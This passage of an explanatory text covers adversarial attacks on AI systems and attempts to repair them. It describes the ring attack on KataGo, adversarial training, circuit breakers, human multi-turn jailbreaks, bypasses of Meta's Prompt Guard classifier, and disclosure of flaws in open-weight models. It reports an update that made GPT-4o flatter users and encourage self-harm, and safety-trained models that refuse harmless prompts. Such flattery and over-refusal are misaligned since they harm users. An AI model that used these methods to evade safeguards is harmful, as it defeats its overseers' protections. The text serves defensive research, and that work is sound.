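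Training the adversary took 2,223 days of computing on an Nvidia V100 GPU, or 10% to 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, depending on the estimate. The adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs, and its wins against KataGo depend on one kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

### The ring of stones

In that position, KataGo's stones form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, gradually fills its liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game. An amateur who saw the danger would capture the small group inside first. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

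A person can learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones in a match against KataGo in July 2026 and won two games to one, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

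In an online discussion of the attack, Wu proposed an explanation for the mistake. KataGo's networks were convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mainly exchanges information with its neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total along the group. If three stretches of a long group have 1, 0 and 2 liberties, the total at the far end is correctly 3. But if the ends join to form a ring, the total can go round again and reach 6, then 9, which makes a group that is about to be captured look safe.

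Wu supported this with test positions in which the error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the small group inside was still surrounded. He estimated that large rings of this kind occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training would only slightly penalize a counting method that fails on them. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main causes.

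Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few sets of values differed sharply. A version of KataGo that Wu had trained on ring positions differed from the older version in much the same places. This suggests where the error arises, though the researchers did not establish what those values compute.

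Other Go programs had the same weakness. Wu ran test positions through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An opponent that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against either program. People who learned the attack have used it to beat several other leading programs.

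### Repairs to KataGo and the attacks that followed

In mid-December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. Wu left the other games unchanged so that the program would keep its ordinary strength. As Go players found other versions of the ring, Wu added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

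The original adversary soon stopped working. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. By the earlier formula for clean runs, its true win rate could still have been as high as 6%, but it had previously won 97% of games against a program that searched over a hundred times as much.

Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary further, this time against repaired networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still attacked a ring, but in a slightly different way.

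*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the series with several of the same researchers. They first attacked a network from December 2023, a year into Wu's repair, with two adversaries. One used another version of the ring, and the other used a new weakness. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained a third adversary against a network from May 2024, and it won with a larger, more oblong ring. The table shows how often each adversary won. Its last column compares the total computation that went into the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total for KataGo.

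| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
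| December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The adversaries' success rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 75% over the three repaired networks. This does not show that the repairs made KataGo worse, because each network faced a different adversary and the researchers varied the training schedule. A less successful adversary may have had a less effective schedule.

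### A different kind of mistake

In the "gift" attack, the adversary steers the game into a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. Once the adversary captures them, KataGo's obvious reply is to recapture one stone, but this would repeat an earlier board position, which the "superko" rule forbids. The adversary therefore gets an extra move and revives a group that had seemed dead. The attack does not involve rings. The researchers started training this adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, to encourage it to find something else.

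KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research, Wu reported that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. His best guess was that the network had generalised too far, because the rule hardly ever affects the right move and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games.

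The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring error. A user could therefore reduce this risk without changing the weights by letting the program search for longer. The 91% success rate was at 512 visits, still above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Longer search would help much less against the larger-ring attack, which still won more than half of games at 65,536 visits.

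### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair had to preserve KataGo's strength for ordinary users, so it used few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive repair on a separate copy. They trained the June 2022 network against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play.

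The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the last adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The adversaries all attacked a ring, but they differed in details such as its size and the shape of the stones inside it, which would make little difference to a human defender.

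The final adversary used 7,337 GPU-days of computation, 26% of the defender's 28,296. This percentage understates the computation used for the attack relative to the defence, because about three-quarters of the defender's total came from KataGo's normal training before the nine rounds began. The rounds themselves added about 6,600 GPU-days, including the training of the earlier adversaries, which is less than the final adversary used.

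The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With 5% of the defender's computation, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. More training did not help. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo at much higher visit counts. The nine rounds therefore gave the program some protection against an unfamiliar attacker, but only when the program searched long enough.

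This protection seems to have slightly reduced playing strength. The unrepaired June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits. Someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games might reasonably prefer the vulnerable version.

### Changing the network's design

If Wu was right about convolutional networks, a different design might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. They estimated that at 32,768 visits it played at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

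The transformer had the same weakness. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause. Both designs learned from self-play, where large rings are rare, so the shortage of examples is a more likely explanation. But the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

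*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favourable result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the ring attack, the attack's chance of success, by the paper's measure, was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. These networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. The test also used recordings of attacks on KataGo, so it does not show how the new design would do against an adversary trained to beat that design.

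### What the repairs changed

Wu attributes this history to the number of possible versions of the ring. Rings differ in size, in the state of the group inside, in the liberties of all the groups involved and in many other ways, and these combine into a vast number of cases. Self-play covers the ordinary fights in Go fairly well, but what the network learns there does not carry over well enough to rings. Each adversary finds one or two of the remaining gaps, and its training does not reward it for finding others. The defender in the nine-round experiment faced attacks in 18% of its games and still lost to a new version of the ring, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that Wu used too few attack positions.

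The repairs increased the compute needed to train an attack from scratch. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days in total, 65% more than the original, and won less often. However, most of that total went into training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Adapting it to the newer network took only about 293 more GPU-days, so an attacker who already has an old adversary needs much less additional compute.

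Repairing a known weakness also takes little computation. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between the start of the repair and May 2024. If computing time was roughly proportional to the number of games, the repair's share of a few tenths of a percent was less than 100 GPU-days, far less than any of the attacks used. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. The difficulty for Wu is that each repair covers attacks he has already seen, so an attacker needs to find only one new attack.

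For this reason, Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become secure if researchers could efficiently produce a wide enough variety of attacks. They also suggest training with a population of different players, which might find weaknesses like the ring without outside help. No test has shown that either idea works against this attack.

They also argue that a Go program should be easy to secure, since the rules allow few moves and the program already plays far better than people. If defences fail in Go, they expect more trouble in open-ended settings. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An attacker in Go also has hundreds of moves in which to steer the game towards a rare position, and so has more control than someone who can submit only a single loan application or image.

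According to KataGo's training website, an official release first supported transformer networks in July 2026, and the developers began moving self-play to them in late August. The website describes these networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones but gives no results against adversaries, and there seems to be no published attack on them. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to suspect that the new ones are vulnerable too, though that program had far less training, and the new networks belong to a run that began including ring positions in 2022. The new weights and the original attack code are public, so outside researchers can test whether the weakness remains.

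## Training later versions to withstand known attacks

Developers of other models can follow the same steps Wu used to repair KataGo. The developer first reproduces the reported failure on the same version with the same settings, then looks for the cause, which may be a gap in the training data, the training objective, the network's design or the software around the model. Knowing the cause helps the developer decide what to change. Wu added data, as Zhao and colleagues did for their retrained judge, while TAR changed the training objective to resist tampering. Tseng and colleagues tried another architecture for Go, and Mistral changed only the software that displayed Le Chat's replies. After retraining, the developer should test the new version with attacks that weren't used in the repair.

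### Training against the worst allowed input

Adversarial training builds attacks into the training itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average, over examples that each consist of an input x and a correct output y. Adversarial training instead solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

δ is a change to the input, up to a size limit set by the developer. The inner part finds the change that does the most damage at the current weights. The outer part finds weights that keep this damage small.

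The lender's model from the earlier example illustrates one training step. Its weights are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, and its constant is −0.3. Suppose the lender is right to reject the applicant whose numbers are 1, 2 and 1 and whose score is −0.2. Suppose also that applicants can shift each number by up to 0.15.

1. Find the worst allowed change. It gives 1.15, 1.85 and 1.15, which score 0.04, an approval.
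2. Calculate the loss on the altered application. A score s corresponds to an approval probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is 0.51 here. The correct answer is a rejection, so the loss is −log(1 − 0.51), or about 0.71. On the unaltered application it would be 0.60.
3. Calculate the gradient for each weight, which is 0.51 times the matching input. This gives 0.587, 0.944 and 0.587 for the three weights, and 0.51 for the constant.
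4. Move everything a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.741, −0.594 and 0.241, and the constant becomes −0.351.

The same applicant now scores −0.56, and the best allowed change raises this only to −0.32. But an honest applicant with the numbers 1, 1.5 and 1, who scored 0.05 under the old weights and got the loan, now scores −0.26 and is refused. Real training averages over many applicants, including those the lender should approve, which limits such mistakes but cannot always prevent them. If a good and a bad applicant differ by no more than 0.3 in every number, allowed changes can make their applications identical, and no model can then get both right.

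In a neural network, the software has to search for the worst change with several gradient steps and repeat the search after every weight update. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about eleven times as much computation. Training on a fixed list of old attacks avoids this extra computation but works much less well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that image classifiers gained meaningful robustness only from training that searched for new attacks as it went along, and only against the kinds of attack in the search.

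### Building text attacks into training

Searching for attacks is the hard part of adversarial training for language models because it takes so much computing time. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing models, also describes a form of adversarial training called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 uses GCG, the gradient search for adversarial text, which needs about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to build one text against a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 uses eight texts in each of 500 training steps, so building them all from scratch would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

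R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 adversarial texts and improving them throughout the training. In each step, the software draws eight texts from the pool and runs five rounds of GCG on each against the current weights. It then updates the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

L(away) = −log(1 − p(target))

L(toward) = −log p(refusal)

L(ordinary) = the usual prediction loss on harmless conversations

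The target is the compliant opening that GCG tries to make the model produce. If an adversarial text gives the target a probability of 0.5 and a refusal a probability of 0.1, the first two losses are 0.69 for the target and 2.30 for the refusal. Once training has moved these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.11. Every 50 steps, the software resets a fifth of the pool of adversarial texts to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

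GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, which is based on Mistral 7B, and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. *HarmBench* suggests that developers may have to train against several different attacks at once.

It is unclear how much adversarial training reduces a model's ordinary ability. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat version of the same base model scored 6.5. *HarmBench* takes this as a sign that general performance was preserved. But in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the chat version scores 7.6 and R2D2 still scores 6.0, a gap about three times as large. Neither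 comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, because the two models also had different fine-tuning.

### Disturbing activations instead of text

Activations, unlike tokens, can change by any small amount, so a few gradient steps are enough to find a damaging disturbance. Latent adversarial training applies the min-max idea to activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat a model as two parts. One part, f, turns the text x into activations, and the other, g, turns the activations into an answer. For each harmful request, the attack looks for a disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer likely:

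min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

Training then looks for weights that make a refusal likely in spite of that disturbance:

min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

A limit on the length of δ restricts how far the attack can move the activations. With a limit of 0.5, for instance, the attack could move activations of (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4) but not to (3, 1). Sheshadri and colleagues applied the attack to four evenly spaced layers, and only at the tokens of the request. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they also penalised changes in its predictions on harmless conversations.

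They expect this to help against unfamiliar attacks because activations represent text more abstractly than tokens do. Many different adversarial texts might push the activations in similar directions, so training the model to withstand that push would protect it against all of them. But some disturbances probably match no text at all, so the model may lose some performance to protection against attacks that nobody could type. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B.

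| | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal training with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack that imposes the start of the answer succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The last column combines disturbances to the four layers and to the vectors that represent the input tokens, so these figures do not show how much the deeper layers contributed. The attack success rates may also be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the outputs and estimated that, in some cases, most of the "successes" counted by the automatic judge were false alarms.

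The method more clearly saves computation. On Llama 2 7B, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, while R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes through the model and about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

The same method can weaken a backdoor when the developer does not know the trigger. This is hard with ordinary adversarial training, which has to find an input that sets off the behaviour. In one earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, ordinary adversarial training even strengthened the backdoor. Disturbing the activations instead can bring out the planted behaviour without the trigger, and training can then suppress it. The developer still needs at least a vague idea of the behaviour, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

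### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues later combined with data filtering, also works on activations but does not simulate an attacker. Zou, Phan and colleagues reasoned that a model has to form certain activations to write a harmful answer, whatever text persuaded it to begin. They therefore trained the model on harmful answers with a loss that pushes its activations away from their original values:

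L(reroute) = max(0, (h(new) · h(old)) / (length of h(new) × length of h(old)))

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activations are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, 3), the loss is 24 / 25, or 0.96. If the new ones are (4, −3), the loss is zero and training no longer pushes the activations apart. After this training, the model tends to produce nonsense or break off instead of completing the harmful answer.

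A second loss measures the distance between old and new activations on harmless conversations, and training keeps this distance small. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start of training, but its share shrinks until the two losses count equally at the end.

The table compares the result with R2D2 on Mistral 7B. The figures for attacks are success rates.

| | Mistral's chat version | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
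|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attack that imposes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in its training, but much worse on average across attacks. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the MT-Bench score. Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations, had an average of 0.8%.

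Zou and colleagues call the attacks unseen because none appeared in training. But they chose the settings for their method, circuit breakers, based on its results against fixed attack texts from *HarmBench*'s validation set. The final test used different harmful requests but many of the same kinds of attack, so it was easier than a test with attacks designed against circuit breakers.

### What other testers found

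Outsiders could soon test the circuit-breaker models, because the company Gray Swan had published them along with the code. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, posted a few days later, reports that the model refused 38.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench, up from 4% before the repair. OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower. The increase had not shown up on MT-Bench, which mostly contains questions that no model would refuse. The same post describes white-box attacks, guided by the model's activations, that easily broke the defence.

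Human testers did well at attacking defended models without access to their internals. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to converse with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including one with circuit breakers, Cygnet, and one with latent adversarial training. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each. They saw only a chat window and could choose among three temperature settings.

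On the three defences with public weights, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, where a request counted as a success if any of the six worked. The testers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet, which no attack using real text had broken in Zou and colleagues' tests. Cygnet had seemed safer than plain circuit breakers in automated tests, but the testers found it easier to break, so a developer who relied on the automated results would have chosen the weaker of the two against this kind of attacker.

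About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, whereas the automated attacks had only one. Li and colleagues advise caution because the comparison does not separate the testers' skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. The distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on one of these defences, since real users can also continue a conversation. The successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

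### Prompt Guard, a filter with two versions

Meta's Prompt Guard is an unusually well-documented case of a vendor revising an open-weight model after an outside report. It is a small 86-million-parameter classifier that checks text before a larger model reads it. It looks for jailbreaks, in which users try to override a model's safeguards, and for prompt injections, like those in CAISI's agent-hijacking tests. Meta made it by fine-tuning an open Microsoft model and released it in 2024 alongside Llama 3.1.

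*Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), a blog post by the security company Robust Intelligence, describes a gap the company found in July 2024 by comparing the classifier's weights with those of its base model. Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it, according to a later version of the post on the blog of Cisco, which now owns Robust Intelligence.

Meta announced Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of a set of security tools, according to The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025). Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) lists several changes. The new version splits text into tokens differently, to resist attacks that exploit this step. It was trained on more data, including material from simulated attacks (red-teaming) on earlier versions. It sorts prompts only into "benign" and "malicious", because Meta had found the old label for injections too broad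 to be useful. Meta also added a smaller version with 22 million parameters and changed the training loss.

| | Prompt Guard 1 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
| Chance that an attack scores above a harmless prompt | 98.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Attacks prevented in simulated agents, at a 3% loss of usefulness | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
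| Time per check | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

To get the figures in the first row, the tester sets the alarm threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts trigger it, then counts how many attacks do. If a service received 100,000 harmless prompts and 100 attacks a day, each version would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. The old version would catch about 21 of the attacks and the new one about 97, so even with the new version, only about one alarm in eleven would be for a real attack.

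The second row shows that version 1 already ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts. Its weakness at the 1% threshold must have come from a small share of harmless prompts with very high scores, which pushed the threshold above most of the attacks. The new loss addresses this. It penalises large negative "energy" on harmless prompts, a quantity that the research behind the loss defines as

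E = −log Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over the classifier's raw scores, one for each label. Scores of 1 and 0 give an energy of −1.3, and scores of 10 and 0 give −10. The penalty therefore discourages extreme scores on harmless text, and this leaves the highest scores to prompts that resemble known attacks.

Meta credits this loss for the rise from 21.2% to 97.5%, so the figure does not measure how well the company closed the gap that Robust Intelligence had reported. Measuring that would require running the reported attack and new variants of it on both versions, and the card reports no such test. Meta's benchmark is also private, so outsiders can check the result only on their own data. It used different datasets from the training, which makes it a reasonable test of unfamiliar prompts. The third row, from a public benchmark for agents, shows a much smaller improvement.

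In June 2025, SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* reported that version 2's new tokenisation could still lead it to misclassify malicious prompts. In the model card, Meta warns that attackers may develop ways around the classifier, asks outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and promises to consider improvements for future versions. The card does not name Robust Intelligence or explain who did the red-teaming that went into the training data, so a reader of the card alone could not tell that an outside finding had preceded the tokenisation change.

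### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

A company can also repeat the whole sequence before release. Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models, and describes the process in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The training team prepared safety data, fine-tuned the model on it along with ordinary data, and ran various benchmarks. It sent the most promising versions to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked separately. The red team's findings then determined what data to add for the next round.

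The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, in a single message or over several turns. The other used publicly known tricks or built up to the request gradually. Automated tools generated many of the conversations and scored the replies, and people checked the scores.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the cycle fixed the problems the red team had found. It is weaker evidence that the models can withstand new attacks, because the red team's reports also guided the training data, and the paper does not say that the test prompts were kept separate from the process of creating that data.

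The finished models also refused harmless requests. On XSTest, which mixes 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Llama 3 8B refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and 2.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium thus refused about five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3 and fewer unsafe ones, though the paper describes Llama 3 as slightly better. Without scores from before the cycle, it is unclear how many of these refusals the safety training caused.

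When Microsoft released Phi-3.5 in August 2024, the red team tested the larger of the two new models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and withstood common jailbreaks in all four languages. Role-playing over several turns still produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four. The tests for Phi-3 had already included conversations of several turns, so the repeated repairs had not fully covered a known kind of attack.

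### Why the test has to adapt to the repair

Since attackers can study a published defence before they choose an attack, the relevant measure is

worst case = max over all attacks of the success rate

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks shows only how often the most successful attack in that set works. The true worst-case success rate is at least that high and may be much higher. Retraining the model on those attacks tends to widen the gap, because it lowers their success rate but may leave other attacks just as effective. A sharp fall in the success rate on an old test set can mean that the model has become robust, or only that it has learned to recognise the attacks in that set.

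Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and Prompt Guard. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They tested each defence on the benchmarks its developers had used, so their results do not rank the defences against each other.

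An adaptive attack has to take account of the whole defended system, including any filter, and use the results of each attempt to improve the next. Running an existing attack program against a new defence does not meet this standard. Nasr and colleagues also include human testers, who remain better than automated search at finding ways around some defences. They recommend that people who propose a defence try to break it themselves and publish it in a form that others can easily test. Publishing the weights and code makes such outside testing much easier.

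They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and ask only whether a defence can be broken. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day should not count as secure in the way that encryption does. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation an attack needs, which is more useful for comparing two versions of a model that can both be broken. But this has to be measured using attacks designed against the new version. Otherwise the estimate will be too high, for the same reason that the success rate was too low.

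Nasr and colleagues also warn against using their attacks as a new training target, because the attacks would then become another fixed set.

### A code-search model tested both ways

Code-search models turn a programmer's question and each piece of code in a collection into lists of numbers, then rank the code by how similar its numbers are to the question's. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing only the names of functions and variables, which doesn't affect what the code does, can make irrelevant code look similar to a chosen question. Attacks built on a small open model, CodeT5+, also worked on larger and closed models.

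The researchers measured search quality by the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct result. If the correct code ranks first for one question, second for another and fourth for a third, the mean is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 58%. When they replaced 10% of the irrelevant code with altered versions, CodeT5+'s score fell from 74.1% to 1.8%, and the closed model Voyage-code-3's fell from 87.1% to 9.5%.

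They then tried to repair CodeT5+ by fine-tuning it to rank the correct code above altered code. They trained one version only on these examples and a "mixed" version on ordinary searches as well. The table shows search quality without an attack and how much each attack raised the similarity between a question and irrelevant code, on a scale where identical directions score 100.

| Version of CodeT5+ | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct code in top five | Attack built on the original CodeT5+ | Attack carried over from another model | Attack built on this version |
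|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 88.0% | +39.9 | +22.3 | +39.9 |
| Altered code only | 34.1% | 42.6% | −22.7 | −15.7 | +7.1 |
| Mixed | 72.3% | 89.4% | +4.0 | +4.4 | +34.7 |

The mixed version searches as well as the original and reduces the effect of the old attacks by 90%, but the reduction was only 13% when Wang and colleagues recalculated the attack using the new weights. The version trained only on altered code resisted the new attack but lost about half its search quality. That version's negative figures mean that the old attacks made irrelevant code look less similar to the question, so the model had learned to rank code lower when it looked altered.

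The mixed version also remained useful to attackers despite fine-tuning. Code altered to fool it raised the similarity in Voyage-code-3 by 22.6 points, not far below the 27.1 points from attacks built on the original CodeT5+.

The experiment covers one small model and two mixtures of training data, and a mixture in between might give a better balance. The researchers do not describe updating the altered code as the weights changed, as R2D2 does with its pool of texts. Their result is therefore evidence against fine-tuning on a set of known attacks, but it does not show whether full min-max training would protect code search with a smaller trade-off.

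## Reporting flaws in models that cannot be recalled

A repaired version of a model protects only the people who switch to it. The developer of a closed model can switch everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In their 2026 survey of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could take that model down or publish a better one, but it could not withdraw the copies people already had.

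### Whom to tell and how long to wait

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor first and delays publishing the details, so that the vendor has time to write a patch and users have time to install it. With an open-weight model, how much a delay helps depends on where the flaw lies and who can still fix it.

Some flaws lie in the software around the model. Mistral patched the leak in Le Chat within days, but people who ran its open weights in other software had to fix the problem themselves.

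A flaw in the weights concerns more people. The developer can train a new version, companies that host the model can add a filter, and anyone who has built a model from it needs to check their own. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, in several countries, so it is hard to establish who is responsible for a fault. Modifying a model may also remove the fault. *Snare* found that adversarial suffixes lost much of their effect on a lightly fine-tuned copy, whereas CrowdStrike found largely the same biases in DeepSeek-R1 and in a smaller model trained on its responses. A report is therefore most useful if it includes a test that the makers of derived models can run.

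Developers of closed models may also need to know about flaws found in open models, because attacks sometimes transfer. Zou and colleagues warned the companies behind several closed models before publishing adversarial suffixes they had built on open ones. The warning gave those companies a chance to protect their services, although nobody could recall the copies of Vicuna, one of the open models.

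Delaying publication of a flaw makes sense for as long as somebody can use the time to protect people. If a web page can hijack a company's agent, publishing the method before a filter is ready puts that company at risk. If a flaw only helps people misuse a model on their own machines, delay achieves much less because they can keep the old copy, and TamperBench showed that they can usually remove its refusals by fine-tuning anyway.

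### Four differences from software

People often defend open models with an argument from open-source software, that every bug is easy to find with enough independent reviewers. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined this argument in October 2026. It is doubtful even for software, since research they cite found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of vulnerabilities. They then describe four ways language models differ from software, even if the developer publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

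| | Open-source software | Language model with open weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where it came from | Anyone can rebuild the program from its code and compare the two bit by bit | Retraining is expensive and almost never produces the same weights |
| Repairing it | A patch usually changes a few lines and arrives through an established update system | Cheap repairs are unreliable, retraining is expensive, and there is no standard way to deliver either |
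| Whom an update protects | Mainly the people who install it, and their customers | Not the victims of someone who misuses an old copy |
| Reading it | People write code so that others can follow it | Nobody can reliably work out the model's behaviour from its weights or data |

Researchers have proposed ways to prove that a set of weights came from the published data and code. One, verifiable training, works for models with about 1 billion parameters but is still impractical for the largest ones. Another runs the training inside a protected area of a chip, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. This method requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's developer, and so far it has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning.

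This first difference matters most when users suspect the developer of planting something, such as a backdoor. It matters less for repairing a known flaw, because a researcher can test the repair by running the reported attack and new variants of it on the new weights, without knowing how the developer produced those weights.

Patching is a more serious problem. Zingg and colleagues note that fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model to hide a vulnerability better instead of removing it, and they conclude that only retraining from scratch can ensure that the vulnerability is gone. Even retraining may not be enough, since Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program from scratch with a different design and it still lost to the ring attack. Zingg and colleagues also accept that it may be impossible to patch a language model so that it produces only safe outputs.

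A good repair also has to reach the people who need it. Someone who runs a model offline may never hear about a new version, and someone who has fine-tuned the old one can't simply replace it. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on its own records, for example, would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and then test the result, since the fine-tuning might weaken the repair. Users can check whether they have an official file by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so a warning that listed the hashes of affected official files would miss every fine-tuned copy.

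Because model weights are hard to interpret, defenders have trouble finding flaws before someone exploits them, and attackers who poison training data can't be sure in advance what the effect will be.

### Harms to users and harms to others

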